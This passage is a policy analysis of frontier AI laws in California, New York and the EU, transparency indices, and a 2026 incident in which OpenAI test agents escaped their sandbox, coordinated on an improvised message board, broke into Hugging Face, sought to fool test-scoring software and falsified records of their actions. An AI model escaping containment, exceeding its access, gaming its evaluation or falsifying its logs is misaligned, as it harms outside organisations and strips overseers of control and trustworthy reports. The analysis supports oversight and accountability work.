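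Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. For example, if a model working inside a company hides code from the software that monitors it, the company must report this if the behaviour shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The company is the first to judge whether it does. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold.

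A report under SB 53 must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Unlike the EU's Code, the law does not require an analysis of the causes or a follow-up report.

### Whistleblowers and fines

With no audits, the state depends heavily on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter.

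Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are "covered". An engineer who notices a falsified test while working on a chatbot's speed would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but the engineer would have less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

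Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

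### The first year

Some companies responded to the law by writing a second framework in addition to their existing one. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework. If only the second counts as the framework the law requires, a company could put its cautious promises there and leave its ambitious ones in the first, where the state cannot enforce them. The ban on misleading statements would limit this, because it covers everything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

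In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first public allegation that a developer had violated California's law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk "high", and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

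In July, after the Hugging Face attack, the Midas Project and the advocacy group Encode told Fortune that one of OpenAI's internal models appeared to have reached the framework's highest cyber risk level, "critical". At that level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before continuing development. Encode had helped sponsor SB 53, so it had an interest in seeing the law enforced.

The Midas Project's September complaint is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.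 OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements.

OpenAI's answer may be adequate for cyberattacks, since it published a Preparedness rating for Astra. The answer is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it never assigned the tiers. If it assigned them but left them out of the system cards, it may have broken the duty to publish a summary of its assessments.

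The possible fine is hard to calculate because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, and $12 million if each missing category did.

### How frameworks change

A promise is difficult to enforce if the company can quietly rewrite it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of leading developers' safety frameworks. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction.

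Companies failed to identify 64% of the changes Zhu traced, or 30% on a more lenient test that accepts a vague mention of the type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. The sample also includes revisions from before SB 53 took effect, and a silent change was not necessarily illegal. But the study shows a gap in the law, because a developer can explain why it changed its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a complete list of changes. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up comparison with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the requirement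 would be easy to meet.

Under the 30-day period for publishing changes, a company could also weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker version on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old version was binding until the company published the new one, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced much of the original with California's definitions, thresholds and public documents. The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* still differs from SB 53 in several ways:

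| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Company may set its own | Office must agree to any change from every three months |
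| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to write further rules | Very limited | Broad |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

If a company discovers a critical safety incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027, it must report it to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by 19 January. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so its office will learn of the same few events sooner but will have no right to a report of a theft that injures nobody.

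Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's running costs. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Because the office has its own income and experienced colleagues in the department, it should be better able than most new regulators to hire people who can interpret the information it receives. It can also add reporting or publication requirements through its rules, without waiting for the legislature.

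An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers California's and New York's laws likely targets.

### Does an enforceable promise improve safety?

Both states let a company decide which risks it can accept and what it will do about them, and then require it to keep its commitments. Neither sets a level of safety that models must meet.

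*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives the fullest defence of this design. It argues that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and collects evidence for better laws later. (One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, and another Anthropic.) Brookings, another think tank, similarly describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. A fixed standard from early 2025 might well have required tests that today's models pass easily or recognise as tests.

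The approach also gives outsiders a legally binding document to hold developers to. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, critics could complain but had no such document to cite. A year later, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system cards with a binding document and identify the missing entries.

The main objection is that the law penalizes developers for making specific commitments. Suppose one developer, Alder, promises in its framework that outside experts will attack every new model for 20 days before release. Another, Birch, promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". Each releases a model after five days of outside testing. Alder risks a fine for breaking its framework, but Birch does not, even though it did the same amount of testing. Alder's lawyers will therefore recommend vaguer wording, like Birch's, for the next version of its framework.

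Existing frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them between 8% and 34%, measured against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, and none scored 25% or more for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Ambiguity can also be useful to a developer. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence depended on how to interpret a sentence in its own framework.

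Verification is the other weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The 2026 allegations fit this description, because a small non-profit made them after reading public documents. It could not have checked the confidential summaries in the same way. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller incident reporting.

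A vague promise puts some pressure on Birch, because customers and legislators can see that it commits the company to very little. But that pressure builds slowly, and most customers will never read a framework. Legislators could reduce the advantage of vagueness without setting a safety level themselves if they required developers to define measurable levels of danger, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Birch could still choose its own threshold, but it would have to state one that others could test.

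## What American, European and Chinese developers publish about their models

Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores AI developers on what they actually publish about their models. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose AI model".) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen developers, including Chinese companies for the first time. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

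### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

The researchers applied the indicators to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1. Two of them, working separately, scored every indicator and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then correct mistakes and supply missing information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

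| Company | Headquarters | Total, out of 100 | Risk indicators, out of 5 | Safeguard indicators, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | US | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | US | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | US | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | US | 31 | 1 | 0 |
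| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of the fall comes from changes to the index rather than from companies disclosing less. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average. Among them, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29.

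Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to write a report for Stanford CRFM's researchers also fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

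### Can the index compare countries?

The nine American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese companies 29. Mistral, the only company from the EU, scored 18 and earned none of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. But the American scores range from 14 to 95, and China's DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to how much it publishes.

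The comparison also favours companies that cooperated. Seven companies, six of them American, averaged 54 after writing their own reports, in which they could reveal things they had never published. For the other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the researchers had to search for public information, and these companies averaged 25. Anthropic came fourth without writing a report, so a company could do fairly well on its published documents alone. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their indicators may reflect American habits, since Chinese companies may work with their government in ways the index does not count.

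Only public information counts toward a company's score. A detailed filing with the CAC or a frank Model Report to the AI Office would not raise the score, even if it gave officials everything they needed.

The 2025 scores also predate most of the effects of the new laws. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher than the others, but the Code came out during the scoring, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's compulsory training summaries to raise later scores. Companies have since published dozens of summaries, but many are too vague to earn much credit in an index whose criteria include naming a company's five largest sources of each kind of data.

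### What a high score means

By a generous count, about 20 of the 100 indicators concern severe risk. These cover risk tests, safeguards, outside evaluators, thresholds for unacceptable risk, reports of security incidents and misuse, and whistleblower protection. Many of the others cover topics such as water consumption, data workers' pay and the company's organisation chart, which are reasonable to ask a large company about but would not help a biosecurity specialist.

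As in the study of the White House commitments, all indicators count equally. A company earns the point for risk tests whatever the results, so a developer could gain it by publishing tests that show its model helps amateurs make nerve gas.

Companies rank differently on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards than they do overall. Anthropic and OpenAI each meet seven, although OpenAI is seventh overall. Writer, which is second overall, meets four.

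IBM meets nine of the ten, but the risk results it reported cover explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. None of these categories is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. That may be reasonable for a small model like IBM's Granite, but it means that a score of 95 measures openness rather than safety.

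Companies publish much more about what their models can do than about the risks they pose. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability tests. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable.

The index made some new information public. Eight of the thirteen companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, while most of the companies in the White House compliance study had published nothing on the subject. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index.

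### Chinese safety commitments

Because the CAC's tests mostly concern prohibited content, the public learns about the dangerous capabilities of Chinese models mainly from voluntary statements and outside research.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The alliance is run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese firms beforehand, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that those firms' absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

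According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the signatories promise to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent and do safety research. AGORA's summary includes no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, which are both central to the Seoul text. A company could claim to have kept most of these promises without publishing any test results.

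### Risk tests by Chinese institutes

The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In July 2025 they published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, which they revised a year later. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, in areas such as hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. This makes it more like Western developers' safety frameworks than the CAC's list of 31 risks.

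The laboratory has also tested models against these lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that no model had crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI assessed those two risks. A February 2026 update to the paper added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for repairing software flaws automatically.

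As far as anyone outside the government knows, no Chinese filing contains the evidence that these reports make public. But the laboratory tested models from many companies as an outsider, so it could report how a model behaved but not what the developer had known before release or why the developer decided to release it.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, by the end of 2024 the organization's database held more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests of frontier risks. The count is good evidence that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but because it includes work by research institutes as well as companies, it is weaker evidence that Chinese developers publish what they find.

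Concordia AI has since begun testing models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

State-backed testers have been slower to publish results on severe risks. CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power", but its May 2025 update reported only how often models invent facts, according to the newsletter ChinAI. All fifteen models in the results did so more than 10% of the time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes later tests by a state-affiliated think tank, which found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Issue #26 reports that CAICT extended its benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026.

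### DeepSeek's two disclosures

DeepSeek published two documents about its models in September 2025, and they had very different readers in mind.

DeepSeek published the first on 1 September, when Chinese rules on labelling AI-made content took effect. Alongside its notice about labels, it described how its models work and how it trains them. It said its training data came mainly from public web pages and third parties, but did not name the sources. It also said that filters removed material such as hate speech, pornography, violence and spam. The document gives ordinary users a rough idea of what a language model is, but contains little useful information about weapons or hacking risks.

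The second was a paper in the journal *Nature* on 17 September about R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. Outside scientists reviewed it before publication, which is rare for a paper on a leading commercial model. The paper reports safety tests on public and in-house benchmarks, in many languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 on its own was moderately safe, about the same as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much safer with added filters.

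According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek also acknowledged that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone can jailbreak the model, and that further training can weaken the model's protections.

But DeepSeek had released R1's weights on 20 January, eight months before the paper came out. The results came too late for anyone who wanted to question that release, though they could help people decide whether to keep using R1 and could inform DeepSeek's next release. The better safety result applies only when R1 runs with DeepSeek's filters, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

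### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Beijing company, gave more useful information about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It disclosed that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

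Moonshot published figures on how much removing cyberattack material limited its new model's gains. Few companies publish such figures for their safeguards. Without the removal, the model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. By these figures, the new model is still far better at hacking than the last, though a reader told only that Moonshot had "removed cyberattack material" might assume it was harmless.

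Moonshot's timing was also better than DeepSeek's. It published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. In that time, a security agency could have read the scores and warned likely targets, though twelve days is little time to test the model and repair what it could break.

Outsiders can check the 81% by running the same test on the published weights. They can't check the 90.5%, which presumably belongs to a version Moonshot never released, and they don't know what Moonshot removed. A company in this position could exaggerate how much capability it had given up.

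Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable safeguards for a model with public weights, because nobody can restore a skill that the model never learned. But a user can still give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search engine. And a model that scores 81% has evidently learned a lot about hacking from the data that remained.

### Open weights as a disclosure

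When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model's weights, outsiders get the model itself, which a system card can't give them. Tse and colleagues argue that researchers can then compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, study its inner workings, and attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. They can do this without the developer's permission and without the developer seeing what they test.

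| What an outsider wants to know | Do the weights help? |
|---|---|
| Can the model write working malware? | Yes, by testing it |
| How much effort does it take to remove its safeguards? | Yes, by trying |
| What data did the developer use, and what did it leave out? | Very little |
| What did the developer's own tests find before release? | No |
| Why did the developer consider the risk acceptable? | No |
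| Does the developer have a more capable model in use internally? | No |

Governments have already used this kind of access. According to Forkast, British and American government institutes assessed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, around the time its weights came out, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from carrying out cyberattacks. TechInformed reported one of the results under the headline *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A small university group might struggle to repeat such work, because the largest open models need a lot of computing power to run and even more to retrain.

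The weights are much less informative about how the developer built the model. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scores 41 releases up to August 2026 on what their developers disclose about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It uses 24 of the index's indicators. An AI model drafted the scores, and both researchers checked them all.

The 27 releases with open weights but limited access to data and code met 5.2 of the 24 indicators on average. The other 14, whose developers also shared much of their code and data, met 16.1. Some of this gap follows from how Islam and Zaman defined the two groups. In the first group, developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 releases, but explained how they had acquired the data for only five.

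Developers also do not consistently become more open with experience. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, and the score for Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 before rising to 8. Mistral's score rose from 1 to 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

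Developers can choose to publish much more. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, compares 39 models on 21 documentation criteria drawn from the EU AI Act. The Swiss model Apertus came first with 38 points out of 42, while the highest-scoring models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tied at 31. The Swiss team designed Apertus with the Act in mind and has published its data and code as well as its weights. The team also has less to lose by publishing than a company that fears copyright lawsuits or wants to keep its methods from rivals.

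Publishing the weights is also the one disclosure that can cause severe harm. Criminals get the same files as researchers, and they can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to people who could not have removed them on their own. The developer cannot take the model back or see who is using it, so it will never have the usage records that help a company like OpenAI notice an attack carried out through its own service.

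Tse and colleagues recommend releasing risky models in stages, and give Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) as an example. In August 2026 the company let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first. It then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI's staff helped write the framework, so its praise for this release is not independent. But the order makes sense, because the testers could report a serious flaw while the company could still keep the weights private.

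## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026

Nothing developers published about their models could have warned Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, of the attack it suffered in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. On 11 July, AI agents that should have had no internet access began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

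Other incidents became known later. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents were moving through its network with the help of an improvised message board | Its own monitoring tool |
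| By 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into its systems | Its own security team |
| 16 July | Public | An unidentified model had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | Hugging Face | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 21 July | Public | The same | OpenAI |
| By late July | US law enforcement and other authorities | Unspecified information | OpenAI |
| 29 July to 16 August | METR, as outside investigator | What the agents did, wrote to each other and reasoned | OpenAI |
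| 26 August | Public | How the agents cooperated, and that OpenAI had received an early alert | METR and OpenAI |
| 11 September | Public | OpenAI agents had targeted the software library RubyGems in May | Outside researchers |
| By 18 September | AI Office | A formal report on Hugging Face, but none on RubyGems | OpenAI |
| By 16 November | California's attorney general | More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI, during the state's investigation |
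| 16 November | Public | That number | The attorney general's lawsuit |

### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public within a week. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A victim may be unable to tell from its own records who deployed the intruding agent.

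OpenAI (2026) identified the models on 21 July as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. A week later it said that the unreleased model was a research prototype, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack and a few more during other tests. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly.

It is less clear when OpenAI realised what was happening. In July it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the California Department of Justice's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, says OpenAI claims that it learned of the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed strange activity on their own network without realising that it had reached another company.

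Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not disclose this until two months later, so no outsider had a chance to question the decision before then.

OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI did not say which authorities or what it told them. No federal law required developers to report such an event as an AI incident, and the White House accord came two months later.

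### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models to analyse the data.

The first visit was planned to last two days. METR then raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited the investigators back. After METR noted in its second report that the data was still incomplete, OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another.

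The investigation revealed facts that nobody else had published. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and some succeeded on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

METR also revised OpenAI's July explanation of the agents' motive, which was that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to a hacking test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored, because many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly and were looking for a way to fool the scoring software. A company that believed the first explanation might only hide its answer keys better, which would make agents with impossible tasks no less likely to cheat.

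OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the dates they could cover, and its terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. METR stated that it had noted in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

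METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face that pressure. On the forum LessWrong, where a copy of the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, if necessary by law.

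METR has called for deeper investigations by outsiders into whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These could take weeks or months, but METR suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first. Its August report was of this narrower kind.

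### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI filed an incident report on the Hugging Face attack with the EU's AI Office. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026) that the company did not file one on the RubyGems incident.

RubyGems is an online library from which programmers download ready-made code. A week earlier, independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the site in May and, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. By then, the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI.

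OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents used as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

That reading may be lawful. The Hugging Face attack resembles the "serious cybersecurity breach" that signatories of the Code of Practice must report within five days. If the agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems and failed, the event was a near miss, for which the Code sets no deadline. But the developer decides how serious an event was while nobody else knows about it. The AI Office could hardly have disagreed with OpenAI's judgement on RubyGems until researchers made the case public.

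### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act required even the Hugging Face report. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Legislators wanted to let laboratories experiment without the duties that come with selling a product. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, and the more capable of the two named models was a prototype the company never intended to release.

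There are three main arguments against applying the exemption:

- **GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI called the other model "pre-release" but not Sol. If Sol was already on the market, testing it again was not testing "prior to" its release.
- **Article 55.** This article covers risks from developing models as well as from selling them, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. However, it applies to "providers", and the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. A laboratory can argue that it is not the provider of a model it never releases.
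- **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) does not exempt tests "in real world conditions", and the agents certainly acted on real servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is a poor description of an escape that nobody planned.

The strength of these arguments therefore depends on which model causes the harm:

| Model involved | How strong is the case for a duty to report? |
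|---|---|
| A released model that the company is testing again | Strong |
| A new model that the company intends to release | Disputed |
| A research prototype that the company will never release | Weak |

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident. This is a problem for safety oversight, because the least predictable models are often the furthest from release.

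The strongest argument for the exemption is that regulators should not supervise every failed experiment. An agent that crashes its own test machine harms nobody, and requiring developers to report it would make more important reports harder to notice. This argument does not cover experiments that break into someone else's computers, so the EU could keep the exemption for work inside the laboratory and still require a report whenever a model, released or not, enters an outside system without permission.

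### From questions to a possible EU investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and, despite the dispute, sent both companies formal requests. Commissioner Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission was asking, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

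In November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission followed up with more specific questions for the developers. Uuk reports that the Commission still had to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission was still assessing the answers on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month and might settle how far the research exemption reaches. The companies may have another defence, because the attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. But that defence would not cover a misleading answer to a request received in October.

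### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

California's SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident did not apply.

It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies, because it requires an increased risk of catastrophe but no injury. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may be too broad, since the clause exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

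OpenAI could answer that the deception was aimed at the software that scored the test, which is not a safety control, and that small falsifications do not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The state's decision that the attack was not reportable is defensible, but it shows how little the law covers, since hundreds of agents can leave a developer's control and attack another company without the developer having to tell Cal OES.

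On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). The company calls this approach "reverse federalism" because states would set the working rules while Congress has passed none.

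Both changes address failures at OpenAI, but neither would on its own have made the attack reportable. A company that monitored every test and discovered an escape within minutes might still not have to report it. To require such reports, legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, for example by dropping the injury condition for cases where a model enters another organisation's systems.

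Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not regard the work as finished.

### California's lawsuit

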